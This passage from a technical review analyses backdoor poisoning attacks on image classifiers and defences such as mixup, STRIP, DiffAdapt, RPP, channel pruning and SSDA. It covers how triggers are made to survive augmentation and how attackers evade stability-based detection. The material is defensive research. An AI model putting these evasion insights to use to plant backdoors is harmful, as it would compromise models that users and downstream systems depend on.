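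The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of poisoned images grows. The paper relies on a theorem by Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), which measures an attack by a cost that is high when the trained model is far from the attacker's goal. If the attacker alters l images, the theorem ensures only that the cost stays above e^(−lε) times its value on clean data. Even with the very strict value ε = 0.01, patching all 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class lowers the bound to e^(−50) of the original cost, which is practically zero. The theorem is therefore useful against a handful of poisoned images, but not against a supplier who controls a whole class.

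### An attacker who knows the augmentation

Borgnia and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how the user would augment the images, but they used targeted poisoning without a trigger. The attack, Witches' Brew, adds faint noise to 1% of the training images so that the network misclassifies one specific, unaltered test image. The informed attacker designs the noise on a network trained with the same augmentation the user applies. The table gives the results over 20 runs as percentages.

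| Training | Success, uninformed attacker | Success, informed attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90 | 90 | 92.1 |
| Mixup, two images | 45 | 72 | 91.5 |
| Mixup, four images | 5 | 55 | 87.5 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 | 91.6 |
| Cutout | 60 | 81 | 91.6 |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5 | 20 | 86.1 |

Mixup failed completely against the patch on a whole class, but here it beat CutMix when the attacker was uninformed. Four-image mixup did very well only when the attacker didn't take it into account. CutMix did slightly better against the informed attacker, but the difference was only about three runs out of 20 and may be due to chance. MaxUp held up best but lowered clean accuracy by six points.

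Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix resists the informed attacker because nobody can predict where the rectangle will fall. That explanation is reasonable for noise aimed at a single test image, but someone planting a backdoor can get around the uncertainty more easily by spreading the trigger over the whole image.

### Mixing clean images to repair a model

These experiments tested mixing as a way to prevent a backdoor from forming. If the starting model already has a backdoor, mixing clean images has the same weakness as any other training on clean images, because no mixture contains the trigger.

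In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) compared two repairs, mixup and cutout, with their own method, which uses a second network as a guide. They fine-tuned backdoored models on clean images amounting to 5% of the training data. The table shows the ASR (%) for each attack.

| Attack and trigger | Before | Mixup | Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a small checkerboard | 100 | 68.2 | 28.2 |
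| Trojan, a small computed square | 100 | 96.2 | 50.2 |
| Blend, an overlay of random noise | 100 | 99.1 | 15.3 |
| Clean-label, a grid plus distortion | 99.2 | 93.8 | 73.3 |
| SIG, faint stripes | 99.9 | 52.1 | 99.9 |
| Refool, an artificial reflection | 95.2 | 8.8 | 91.9 |
| Average | 99.0 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Average clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 77.9% with mixup and to 81.5% with cutout. Neither is a dependable repair.

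Li and colleagues concluded that such augmentations help only when the altered images resemble the trigger. The black square that cutout leaves looks a little like the BadNets checkerboard, and a mixup image resembles a photograph with a reflection in it. In the toy model, these images have an m(x) slightly above zero and a label that is not systematically the target class, so training on them lowers w. But this doesn't explain why cutout worked so well against an overlay of random noise.

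The augmentation settings also matter. This comparison used a 3×3 cutout. In the same paper's main experiments, fine-tuning with a 9×9 cutout, random crops and flips left BadNets at 17.2% and the six attacks at an average of 37.4%.

### Moving or altering the trigger

Another possibility is that a trigger stops working when it no longer looks exactly as it did in training. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li and colleagues moved a 3×3 patch by two or three pixels in the test images, and the ASR fell from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey parts of the patch also sharply reduced the ASR, while brightening them made no difference. This sensitivity is why flipping the test images, or shrinking and padding them, worked so well as defences in their experiments.

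That result probably overstates how fragile a poisoned dataset would be in practice. Li and colleagues randomly cropped the clean images before adding the patch, so the patch stayed in the same place throughout training. A user who randomly crops images that are already poisoned moves the patch around, which teaches the network to recognise it in several positions.

An attacker who controls the training can do the same on purpose. When Li and colleagues randomly flipped, shrank and padded the poisoned images during training, the patch attack kept an ASR of 100% against every transformation they tried. The ASR stayed at 98.7% or more for a fainter version of the patch, and ranged from 86.0% to 98.7% for the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. The attacker had trained on the same kinds of transformation that the defender used, which is the most favourable case for the attack. But the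 backdoor also worked in a few photographs of printed images, taken from different distances, where the ordinary version failed.

More recent attacks assume that the training images will be augmented. Li and Gao (2025), in *A Robust Attack*, form the trigger by combining the image with a shifted copy of itself, and they report that it withstands rotation and cropping. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) studies a different kind of augmentation, in which a generative model produces new variants of the training images. This weakened most existing clean-label attacks on average, with COMBAT losing 14.84%. An attack designed for this setting reached nearly 100% on subsets of CIFAR-10 and of the face dataset CelebA, and 39.91% on a set of 196 kinds of car. Augmentation can therefore disrupt an attack that wasn't designed to survive it, but this is little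 evidence that it would disrupt one that was.

### Mixing in training without labels

Self-supervised learning has no class labels to mix, so a variant called i-CutMix pastes rectangles in the usual way but trains the network to match each composite with both of its source images, in proportion to the area each one fills.

Two papers disagree about how i-CutMix compares with filtering. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) introduced a filter called PatchSearch and rated it above i-CutMix. Qian and colleagues found that i-CutMix gave higher accuracy than PatchSearch while keeping the ASR low. One likely reason is that PatchSearch discarded many clean images, which harms training. In their ImageNet-100 runs at 0.5% poisoning, it discarded about 12,800 of roughly 127,000 training images on average, and only 5.4% of the discarded images contained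 the trigger. Both papers found that filtering and i-CutMix work better together than separately, although Qian and colleagues tested i-CutMix with only one target class, "rottweiler".

In semi-supervised learning, *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) uses mixup to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in two other steps, which had already reduced the ASR from 90% to 1%. It mixes unlabelled images that the model classifies confidently with clean labelled images, which get the larger weight. For example, if a poisoned image classified as "bird" is mixed at a weight of 0.3 with a labelled cat, the trigger becomes faint and the label becomes 70% "cat".

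According to the paper, the trigger remains visible in the mixture. In the toy model, the trigger's strength still matches the "bird" share of the label, so this kind of mixing would probably be a poor defence on its own.

### MixAdapt: blending backgrounds during adaptation

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust the Unlabeled Target Data?*, designed a form of mixing specifically for model adaptation. They reasoned that poisoned images are hard to find when the data have no labels and an unfamiliar style. Their defence, MixAdapt, therefore spreads any trigger across the whole dataset:

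1. The starting model gives every image a pseudo-label, refined with class centroids as in SHOT.
2. Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heat map of the regions behind a prediction, marks the parts of the image that support this label.
3. Subtracting the heat map from 1 gives a mask m, which is close to 1 in the background and close to 0 on the object.
4. In each batch, every image i receives part of the background of another image j, chosen at random:

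   x'_i = (1 − ωm_i) ⊗ x_i + ωm_j ⊗ x_j

5. The usual adaptation method, such as SHOT or NRC, trains on the blended images.

Here ⊗ is again pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and ω sets the strength of the blend. Sheng and colleagues set ω to 0.3 or 0.4 and calculated the masks only once. At ω = 0.3, a pixel in the background of both images keeps 70% of its value and takes 30% from the other image. A pixel on the object keeps its full value, so the object remains recognisable.

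Unlike mixup, MixAdapt does not mix labels. A cat image that receives part of the background from a bird image with a trigger patch should still count as a cat, although it now contains some of the trigger. The label therefore no longer changes in proportion to the amount of trigger in the image, as it does with mixup.

In the toy model, such a cat image pushes w down by p·m(x), where p is the probability of "bird". If the image has content scores of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "bird" and contains 30% of a patch, the push is about 0.005 when w is 0 and about 0.26 when w is 20. This suggests that MixAdapt does more to limit a backdoor's growth than to prevent it from starting.

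Sheng and colleagues tested MixAdapt against an attacker who could query the starting model. The attacker poisoned every image that the model assigned to the target class, plus half as many again from the next most likely candidates. With SHOT on OfficeHome, MixAdapt reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of the Hello Kitty overlay from 29.7% to 9.9% and that of a computed perturbation from 23.4% to 3.6%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 and 1.2 points, respectively. On Office, the overlay's average ASR fell from 75.9% to 35.5%, which leaves a usable backdoor. In one miniDomainNet task, from clip art to sketches, the perturbation's ASR fell only from 48.9% to 38.9%.

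Against a version of BadNets with fixed noise in all four corners, MixAdapt cut the attack success rate from 35.2% to 2.8%, while accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 76.0%. This result comes from a single task, which Sheng and colleagues chose because the attack worked on it. The attack failed on most other tasks even without a defence.

They also tested the same kind of blend without the masks, using NRC and the perturbation trigger. Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

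| Benchmark | No defence | Blend without masks | MixAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 45.3 / 86.2 | 31.0 / 80.1 | 20.2 / 83.3 |
| OfficeHome | 22.3 / 69.7 | 11.3 / 61.7 | 8.3 / 66.8 |
| miniDomainNet | 23.6 / 80.9 | 9.4 / 78.3 | 10.3 / 80.1 |

Even the plain blend weakened the backdoor, whereas mixup had no effect on a fully patched class in Borgnia and colleagues' experiments. A plausible reason is that the plain blend, unlike mixup, leaves the labels unmixed. The masks in MixAdapt mainly protect accuracy, which fell on OfficeHome by 8.0 points with the plain blend and by 2.9 with MixAdapt.

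The masks also create a gap in the defence. They are close to zero on the object, so a patch placed there would mostly stay where it is and not spread to other images.

MixAdapt was also tested against a fairly weak attack. With NRC on OfficeHome and poison selected by true label, the overlay in those tests reached an average ASR of 27.4% before any defence. The corresponding figure in the later study by Sheng and colleagues, which introduced DiffAdapt, was 86.9%.

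## Can random noise show which adaptation data to distrust?

Instead of altering every image, a user can try to find the suspicious ones and give them less influence on training. Stable predictions are one possible sign of poisoning. If a model has learned a backdoor, disturbing an image that contains the trigger, for example with random noise, often changes the model's prediction very little.

In the toy classifier, suppose a clean bird's "bird" score is 4 points above its "cat" score, which gives "bird" a probability of 98%. With w = 6, a patch raises that lead to 10. If noise then lowers both leads by 5, the probability of "bird" falls to 27% for the clean bird but stays above 99% for the patched one. The patched bird's content and trigger both point to "bird", so noise must outweigh both to change the prediction.

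In a patched cat, only the patch supports "bird". With the same w, "bird" leads by only 2, and the same noise changes the prediction back to "cat". Stability should therefore reveal poisoned adaptation images, which really do show birds, more reliably than the patched cats that an attacker submits later, unless the backdoor is very strong.

The sign also appears only after the model has learned the trigger. At w = 0, patched and unpatched birds are equally stable. A defender checking training data this way has to let the backdoor form before looking for the images that caused it.

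### STRIP: blending test images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, used stability to check the images that reach a deployed classifier. The defender needs a small set of clean images and follows four steps:

1. Blend the incoming image with each of N clean images in turn.
2. Classify the N blends.
3. Calculate the entropy of each prediction in bits, that is, with logarithms to base 2.
4. Average the N entropies and reject the image if the result is below a threshold.

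If the model gives a blend a 50% probability of being a bird and 50% of being a cat, the entropy is 1 bit. At 99% bird and 1% cat, it is 0.08 bits. To set the threshold, the defender measures the entropy of clean images and chooses what share of them can be wrongly rejected.

Gao and colleagues explain the method with a handwritten 8. When they blended it with other digits, the model classified the blends as various numbers. With the trigger added, it classified every blend as a 7, the digit the attacker chose. However, the average entropy measures the uncertainty within each prediction, not the disagreement between predictions. If the model confidently classified one blend as a 3 and the next as a 0, both entropies would be close to zero. The method therefore works only if blending makes the model's predictions on clean images uncertain, as it did in these experiments.

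With N = 100, STRIP detected all 2,000 triggered images in tests on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, at a threshold that rejected 0.5% of clean images. When the trigger was a small square on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85% of triggered images while rejecting 1% of clean ones. It also detected a Hello Kitty overlay at 30% opacity, but only narrowly, since the highest entropy of a triggered image was 0.0024 and the lowest of a clean image was 0.0035. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, and the check then took about 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for ordinary classification.

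STRIP has trouble with triggers that work only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that made a model label seven classes of CIFAR-10 images as "horse" but had little effect on ships and trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but the researchers concluded that a defender without any triggered examples would probably miss the attack.

An attacker can also train the model to make uncertain predictions on blended images. When Gao and colleagues tried this, clean and triggered images had similar entropies, but a defender would notice that all of them were above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a more careful version that made the two sets of entropies nearly identical and kept them close to their original values.

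### Mellivora Capensis: finding poison in labelled training data

Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mellivora Capensis*, moved the check from test images to training images. Their method needs no clean reference set, but it does need labels:

1. Train a model on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. Disturb a random patch of each image and measure how much the prediction changes.
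3. Treat the images whose predictions change most as clean, and train the model to get them wrong.
4. Continue training on the remaining images, and repeat the check several times.
5. Keep every image that the resulting model misclassifies, and train a new model on those.

The repeated training produces a model that is bad at the ordinary task and very good at recognising the trigger. Any image whose label it still predicts correctly is therefore suspect. In an optional last step, the new model relabels the suspect images and trains on them too.

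Pu and colleagues calculate the disturbance from the model's gradients, in the direction that changes each prediction fastest, rather than using random noise. Even so, histograms showed that the scores of clean and poisoned images overlapped. The method therefore relies on only the most sensitive images in each round instead of trying to separate the two groups all at once.

The theoretical argument treats the network as a kernel regression, in which every training image votes for its own label and similar images have more votes. The probability of the target class t for an image x is

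φ_t(x) = [Σ Q(x, x_i)·y_i + Σ Q(x, x'_i)] / [Σ Q(x, x_i) + Σ Q(x, x'_i)]

Q(x, z) = e^(−2γ‖x − z‖²)

Here x_i are the clean training images, y_i is 1 for those in the target class and 0 for the rest, x'_i are the poisoned images, and γ is a positive constant that sets how quickly votes fade with distance. A patched image is closer to the patched copy of a training photograph than to the unpatched original, because the patches match. If the training set has as many patched images as clean ones, the patched ones carry more weight in the vote, so the target class gets a probability of at least one half.

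The theorem covers much less than the experiments do. It applies as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones, whereas Pu and colleagues mostly tested 5% poisoning, or 20 clean images for every poisoned one. For the patched images to outweigh the clean ones at that rate, a matching patch would have to make each patched image count about 20 times as much as a clean one. A conspicuous trigger might do that, but the theorem does not show it. The final inequality of the proof also contains no term for the disturbance, so it cannot rule out a disturbance that covers the trigger.

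The argument further assumes that the attacker gives the poisoned images false labels, which is impossible in model adaptation.

The experimental results are much stronger than the theory. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 74.5% to 0.3% and clean accuracy from 85.8% to 84.3%. The ASR stayed at zero when Pu and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 20% for seven of the attacks. On Imagenette, which has about 9,500 training photographs, accuracy fell much more, from 94.1% to 70.2% on average over five attacks. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small size, which makes each discarded image a greater loss.

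The many ASRs of exactly 0.00% are a little surprising. Pu and colleagues also report 0.00% for an undefended model trained on clean data, and that model misclassified 12% of clean images. It would normally assign some of those images to the target class, so their ASR figures may be lower than other researchers would have measured.

### DiffAdapt: weighting classes by their stability

Step 5 of Mellivora Capensis compares predictions with labels, which the user of unlabelled adaptation data does not have. Sheng and colleagues designed DiffAdapt for this situation:

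1. Adapt the starting model in the usual way, for example with SHOT or NRC. If the data contain poison, the adapted model learns the backdoor.
2. Add random noise to each image and measure how much the adapted model's prediction changes.
3. Group the images by pseudo-label and average the changes within each group.
4. Run the adaptation again, with each image weighted by the average for its group.

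The paper describes the noise as Gaussian when explaining the method but uniform when listing the experimental settings, so it is unclear which kind produced the results.

The following example has three classes and eight images. The changes are invented, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1.

| Image | Pseudo-label | Change under noise | Weight in second adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird with trigger | bird | 0.04 | 0.15 |
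| Bird with trigger | bird | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Bird with trigger | bird | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Clean bird | bird | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Clean cat | cat | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Clean cat | cat | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Clean dog | dog | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Clean dog | dog | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The "bird" group averages (0.04 + 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.42) / 4 = 0.15, so each bird gets less than half the weight of a cat. DiffAdapt correctly picks out the poisoned class, but not the poisoned images within it. The clean bird is less stable than either dog, yet gets only half a dog's weight. The most stable triggered bird gets a weight of 0.15, nearly four times its own score.

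Weighting each image by its own score would look better in this table, but predictions also change easily when the model was already unsure. Individual weights would therefore favour the most doubtful images, whose pseudo-labels are most often wrong, over clear photographs that the model recognises easily. Averaging the scores within a class evens out these differences.

In the toy model, the lower weight reduces each triggered bird's push on w but doesn't change its direction. The clean birds, which help the model recognise birds by their content, lose influence at the same rate, so the trigger is as good a cue within the "bird" group as before. DiffAdapt slows the backdoor's growth without removing its cause, and a longer second adaptation might undo some of the benefit.

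### Results with two triggers

DiffAdapt works very well in some of Sheng and colleagues' experiments and poorly in others. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Benchmark | Trigger | Choice of poisoned images | Adaptation | ASR, no defence | ASR, DiffAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Perturbation | True label | SHOT | 81.6 | 15.4 |
| Office | Perturbation | True label | NRC | 57.6 | 6.0 |
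| OfficeHome | Perturbation | CLIP's pseudo-labels | SHOT | 90.7 | 7.1 |
| OfficeHome | Blended | True label | SHOT | 80.8 | 69.6 |

The pseudo-label attack can also poison some images from outside the target class, yet DiffAdapt cut its ASR by more than 80 points. A likely reason is that the adapted model assigns most of these images to the target class, so DiffAdapt groups them with the other poisoned images.

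The defence clearly failed against the Hello Kitty overlay on OfficeHome, where more than two in three triggered images still ended up in the target class. Fine-pruning, an older method that removes little-used channels from a trained network, did slightly better in the same comparison, with 63.3% ending up there.

The number of classes does not explain the failure, since DiffAdapt succeeded against the perturbation on the same benchmark. Noise may disturb images with the overlay about as much as clean images, so that the target class keeps a normal weight. Alternatively, the target class may get a low weight but still influence training enough to establish the overlay as a trigger. The second explanation fits better with other researchers' finding that noise or blending reveals Hello Kitty overlays fairly well, although they tested classifiers trained with labels.

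DiffAdapt lowers clean accuracy by about two to three points, and it roughly doubles the computation because the user adapts the model twice. Most of the lost accuracy probably comes from clean classes that also received low weights, since the target class is too small to account for most of it. SHOT raised average accuracy on OfficeHome by 11.4 points, and the target class made up about 2.5% of the images. If that class lost the whole benefit of adaptation, overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.3 points.

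The same calculation shows that overall accuracy barely reflects accuracy on clean images of the target class. Users who care about that class would need to measure its accuracy separately.

### When a clean class is unusually stable

DiffAdapt always gives some class the lowest weight, even if the data contain no poison. Classes differ in stability for harmless reasons, such as some objects having a simple, distinctive shape or some classes having far more images than others.

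Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, studied the effect of class size. Their method trains a preliminary model on labelled data that may contain poison, and then gives every image x its own score:

ΔP(x) = average of max_k |p_k(x) − p_k(x + ε)|

where ε is Gaussian noise and p_k is the probability of class k. For each noisy copy the score takes the largest change in any class's probability, and three copies per image were enough. The defender calculates the same score for 100 images known to be clean and flags any training image that scores below roughly the lowest 5% of them.

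In tests on photographs of house numbers, the boundary between clean and poisoned images was about 0.5 when all classes had the same size. When the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smaller ones, the boundary fell to about 0.001 because the uneven class sizes made predictions for clean images extremely stable too. RPP adjusts to this because its clean reference images shift in the same way. DiffAdapt has no such reference and can only compare the classes with each other.

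However, a reference set does not prevent false alarms. The table gives results, in per cent, on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class was twice the size of the others. STRIP is the comparison, and WaNet is an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image.

| Attack | Poison flagged, RPP | Clean images flagged, RPP | Poison flagged, STRIP | Clean images flagged, STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
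| BadNets | 96.7 | 3.2 | 90.2 | 18.9 |
| Blend | 89.5 | 9.3 | 77.8 | 26.3 |
| SIG | 93.0 | 4.7 | 88.6 | 30.7 |
| WaNet | 90.6 | 8.8 | 10.5 | 33.2 |

Even the best result here would mean flagging more clean images than poisoned ones if few images were poisoned. Among 10,000 images with 100 poisoned, the BadNets rates give about 97 correct flags and 317 false ones. STRIP also did much worse on clean images than in its original tests.

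Lin and colleagues proved an upper limit of about 6% on the false alarm rate for their settings. In one series of experiments on CIFAR-10, the actual rate ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%. The proof assumes that clean training images and clean reference images behave alike, but the preliminary model has trained only on the training images. Networks tend to be more confident about images they have trained on, which would make those images look suspiciously stable.

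RPP's score needs no labels, so a user with 100 trustworthy photographs in the style of the adaptation data could in principle apply it before adapting the model, and then lower the weight of individual images instead of whole classes. But Lin and colleagues tested it only on models trained with labels.

### When poison is spread out

DiffAdapt's averages are most informative when the attacker poisons nearly all of one class, as in the main experiments by Sheng and colleagues. Suppose triggered images have an average change of 0.05 and clean ones 0.40. If the attacker poisons a quarter of the birds, the class average is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.31, about the same as for the dogs in the example above. The birds would then keep nearly their full weight. However, a lower poisoning rate also weakens the backdoor.

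An attacker who controls the whole dataset can do better by putting a different trigger on every class. All the averages then fall together, and no class stands out. STRIP does not have this weakness because it tests each image separately. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers for ten target classes in one CIFAR-10 model. STRIP separated clean from triggered images perfectly for most of the triggers, and in the worst case it missed 0.1% of triggered images.

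### When the trigger is fragile

A trigger that stops working under noise does not keep the model's predictions stable on images that contain it. Lin and colleagues added noise to patched test images and measured how many the model still classified as the target class. The noise levels are standard deviations, and the other figures are percentages.

| CIFAR-10 training set | No noise | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1.0 | Noise 1.5 |
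|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal class sizes | 100.0 | 84.6 | 77.4 | 68.3 |
| Largest class 10 times the smaller ones | 99.7 | 94.8 | 89.3 | 83.9 |
| Largest class 200 times the smaller ones | 100.0 | 99.1 | 97.5 | 93.1 |

At the highest noise level, the attack's success fell by nearly a third when the classes were equal in size. It fell much less when the classes were very uneven, because the target was the largest class and the model was already biased towards predicting it. The test images came from other classes, so the trigger had to override their content. Noise should change the model's predictions less on poisoned adaptation images, because their content and the trigger both favour the target class.

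The kind of disturbance matters at least as much as its strength. In experiments by Li and colleagues, moving a patch by two or three pixels halved the success of one attack. Chen, Wu and Wang (2022) built a defence on the assumption that poisoned images are more sensitive than clean ones to transformations such as rotation, which is the opposite of DiffAdapt's assumption. Both assumptions can hold, since noise usually leaves a trigger in place while rotation changes its position and shape, but neither is reliable for every trigger. When Pu and colleagues tested the rotation-based defence against the SIG attack, it left an ASR of 0.3% on Imagenette but 93.5% on CIFAR-10.

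Abbasi and colleagues warn that attackers can evade checks of this kind with triggers that differ from image to image or withstand transformations. The main paper on DiffAdapt reports no test with an attacker who knows the defence. Lin and colleagues tested RPP against such an attacker, who added noise as well as the trigger to a fifth of the poisoned images and kept their true labels, to make the model less certain about triggered images. RPP still found 90.0% of the poisoned images when the classes were equal in size, but only 59.7% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the others.

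## How can a backdoored starting model be adapted safely without labels?

Adapting a backdoored model on clean images may leave the backdoor almost intact. In *SSDA*, Ahmed, Al Arafat and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OfficeHome's real-world photographs, a fifth of which carried the BadNets patch. They then used SHOT to adapt it to clean, unlabelled artistic images. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% before adaptation and 99.6% after it. For two other triggers, the ASR after adaptation was 98.1% with a Hello Kitty overlay and 99.9% with WaNet's slight warping.

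This fits the toy classifier, in which training on clean images leaves the trigger weight w unchanged.

How well the backdoor survives adaptation varies. Across the twelve OfficeHome tasks, the overlay trigger's attack success rate (ASR) after SHOT ranged from 27.0% to 99.0%. Switching to another adaptation method did not solve the problem. With the patch trigger, four methods left ASRs of 61% to almost 100% on two tasks.

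Most repair methods need data that the user does not have. For example, Neural Attention Distillation needs labelled images, and filters such as SPECTRE need the original training data. In the AdaptGuard work, Sheng and colleagues tested ANP, a pruning method that removes parts of a network that are sensitive to small changes in the weights. They gave it half of the clean original data, which a user would not have. On Office, ANP raised accuracy on images with the overlay only from 16.8% to 18.1%. On OfficeHome, it left the models trained on real-world photographs able to classify only about 2% of clean images correctly after adaptation.

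### Pruning without data

Channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP) uses only the model's weights. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a backdoor lets a small change in the image cause a large change in the output, so the channels behind it (individual pattern detectors within a layer) should be unusually sensitive.

A channel's Lipschitz constant is the largest change in its output per unit of change in the image. This constant is at most the channel's own spectral norm multiplied by the spectral norms of all earlier layers. The spectral norm of a weight matrix W is the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector z:

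σ(W) = max ‖Wz‖ / ‖z‖

The earlier layers contribute the same factor to every channel in a layer, so CLP compares only the channels' own norms:

1. Arrange the weights of each channel k as a matrix W_k and calculate σ(W_k).
2. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation s of these norms within the layer.
3. Remove every channel with σ(W_k) > μ + u·s.

If the norms in a layer average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then setting u = 3 removes any channel with a norm above 1.6.

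On CIFAR-10, pruning with a threshold of u = 3 cut the average attack success rate (ASR) over seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. On Tiny ImageNet, u = 5 cut the ASR from 97.5% to 1.9% and lowered accuracy by 1.0 points. Pruning a model took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. The best threshold depends on the network. Values between 3 and 4 usually worked, but VGG-16 needed about 9. A user with neither labels nor the trigger cannot measure accuracy or ASR, so they have no direct way to choose u.

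CLP did much worse in model adaptation. When Ahmed and colleagues used it to prune the model they had adapted from photographs to art, the ASR fell to 15.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 74.2% to 56.5%.

The link between large norms and backdoors also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied CLP to feature extractors backdoored before release. They tried every u from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, and none gave both a low ASR and high accuracy. In an ordinary classifier trained on patched images, channels with larger norms tended to respond more strongly to the trigger. In an extractor backdoored by the DRUPE attack, the norms did not reliably indicate how strongly channels responded to the trigger.

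### SSDA: pruning, relabelling and shrinking weights

SSDA prunes the model before adaptation, so that training can repair the damage:

1. Adapt an unpruned copy of the starting model with SHOT and store its pseudo-labels.
2. In another copy, set the weights of every channel in the feature extractor with σ(W_k) > μ + γ·s to zero. The channels stay in the network and can learn again.
3. Train the pruned copy on the stored pseudo-labels, with a penalty on large weights.

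The loss in step 3 is

L = L_CE + (λ/N)·Σ trace(W_kᵀW_k)

L_CE is the usual classification loss, N is the number of convolutional layers, and the sum covers all their channels. Ahmed and colleagues set γ to 1 and λ to 100 in all their main experiments.

Pruning with γ = 1 is much harsher than CLP with u = 3. If the norms were normally distributed, it would remove about 16% of the channels instead of about 0.1%. SSDA therefore takes its pseudo-labels from an unpruned copy, which can still classify the images.

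The penalty is simpler than it looks. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to penalise large spectral norms, which are slow to calculate during training, so they used trace(WᵀW) as an upper bound. That trace is the sum of the squares of all the weights in W, or the squared Frobenius norm. For a single weight v, the gradient of v² is 2v, so at learning rate η the penalty changes the weight in each update to

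v·(1 − 2ηλ/N)

Every weight shrinks by the same proportion, regardless of its channel's spectral norm. This is weight decay, a standard part of training, but far stronger than usual. ResNet-50 has about 50 convolutional layers, so λ = 100 corresponds to a weight-decay setting of about 4, whereas 0.0005 is a common choice.

The stated bound, σ(W) ≤ trace(WᵀW), also fails when the norm is small. For the one-by-one matrix W = [0.5], the spectral norm is 0.5 but trace(WᵀW) is 0.25. The proof mistakenly compares a singular value with a sum of squared singular values, and the correct bound is σ(W)² ≤ trace(WᵀW). This error does not stop the penalty from working, because a trace close to zero still forces the spectral norm close to zero.

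Weight decay may explain how SSDA can erase a backdoor using only clean images. In the toy model, clean images keep restoring the weights that recognise content, but not w. If each update shrinks w by 1%, w falls from 6 to 2.2 after 100 updates and to 0.3 after 300. The model classifies the patched cat from the earlier example as a cat again once w drops below 4.

The penalty strength, λ, has to be about right. In a sweep in the supplement to *SSDA*, adapting from art to clip art with λ = 50 left an ASR of 26.3%, and λ = 100 reduced it to 4.3%. At λ = 200, accuracy fell from 56.8% to 20.6%. A user without labels could easily miss the useful range on a new dataset.

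### Where SSDA works and where it fails

The following table shows the published SSDA results averaged over all twelve OfficeHome tasks and all six Office tasks. The last column gives the result for the worst single task. All figures are ASRs in per cent.

| Benchmark | Trigger | SHOT | SSDA | SSDA, worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | BadNets | 89.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| OfficeHome | Blended | 79.4 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
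| OfficeHome | WaNet | 94.1 | 7.7 | 39.8 |
| Office | BadNets | 83.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Office | Blended | 81.9 | 9.6 | 31.7 |
| Office | WaNet | 86.7 | 29.0 | 56.0 |

On the photo-to-art task, SSDA reduced the attack success rate of BadNets from 99.6% to 3.1%, while accuracy barely changed, from 74.21% to 74.17%. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of SHOT's on every task in the table, presumably because the pruned model learns from SHOT's pseudo-labels.

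The best results may understate how well SSDA works. With BadNets, it left an ASR of exactly 2.61% on both Office tasks that end in the DSLR images and 3.65% on both that end in the Webcam images. These rates correspond to 13 of the 498 DSLR images and 29 of the 795 Webcam images. A likely explanation is that the testers also put the trigger on images that really belonged to the target class and counted the correct answers as successful attacks. If so, the true ASR on these tasks was close to zero.

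That effect is far too small to explain the failures against WaNet. After SSDA, WaNet's ASR was 56.0% and 55.4% on the two tasks ending in DSLR, 37.0% and 18.4% on the two ending in Webcam, and below 4% on the two ending in Amazon, which has 2,817 images. On OfficeHome, the three highest WaNet figures came from adaptation to art, the smallest of its four sets. The failures may occur because a small dataset gives fewer updates per pass, so the trigger's weights have less time to decay. If so, training for longer might help, but the published experiments do not test this.

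SSDA also left noticeable ASRs for two other attacks with faint triggers. The supplement to *SSDA* reports ASRs of 10.5% and 19.3% for BppAttack on two OfficeHome tasks, and 10.4% and 10.9% for ISSBA. Without a defence, three of these four ASRs were above 90%, and the other was 43.9%.

Ahmed and colleagues also measured what each part of SSDA contributed, but their table appears to mix two attacks. Its baseline row matches their main results for BadNets, while its last row matches those for WaNet. The table below replaces the baseline row with the WaNet baseline from their main results. Each cell gives accuracy, then ASR, in per cent.

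| Training | Art to clip art | Clip art to art |
|---|---|---|
| SHOT alone | 56.7 / 93.1 | 67.9 / 98.9 |
| Pruning, then SHOT | 10.8 / 42.1 | 16.7 / 66.1 |
| Pruning, then pseudo-labels from the unpruned copy | 56.5 / 34.8 | 67.7 / 47.6 |
| The same with the penalty | 56.8 / 4.3 | 68.0 / 14.3 |

The published baselines were 74.2% and 96.3%, so the mix-up made SSDA look slightly less effective than it was. The comparison has no run with the penalty but without pruning. The penalty is such strong weight decay that it might account for much of SSDA's effect without pruning.

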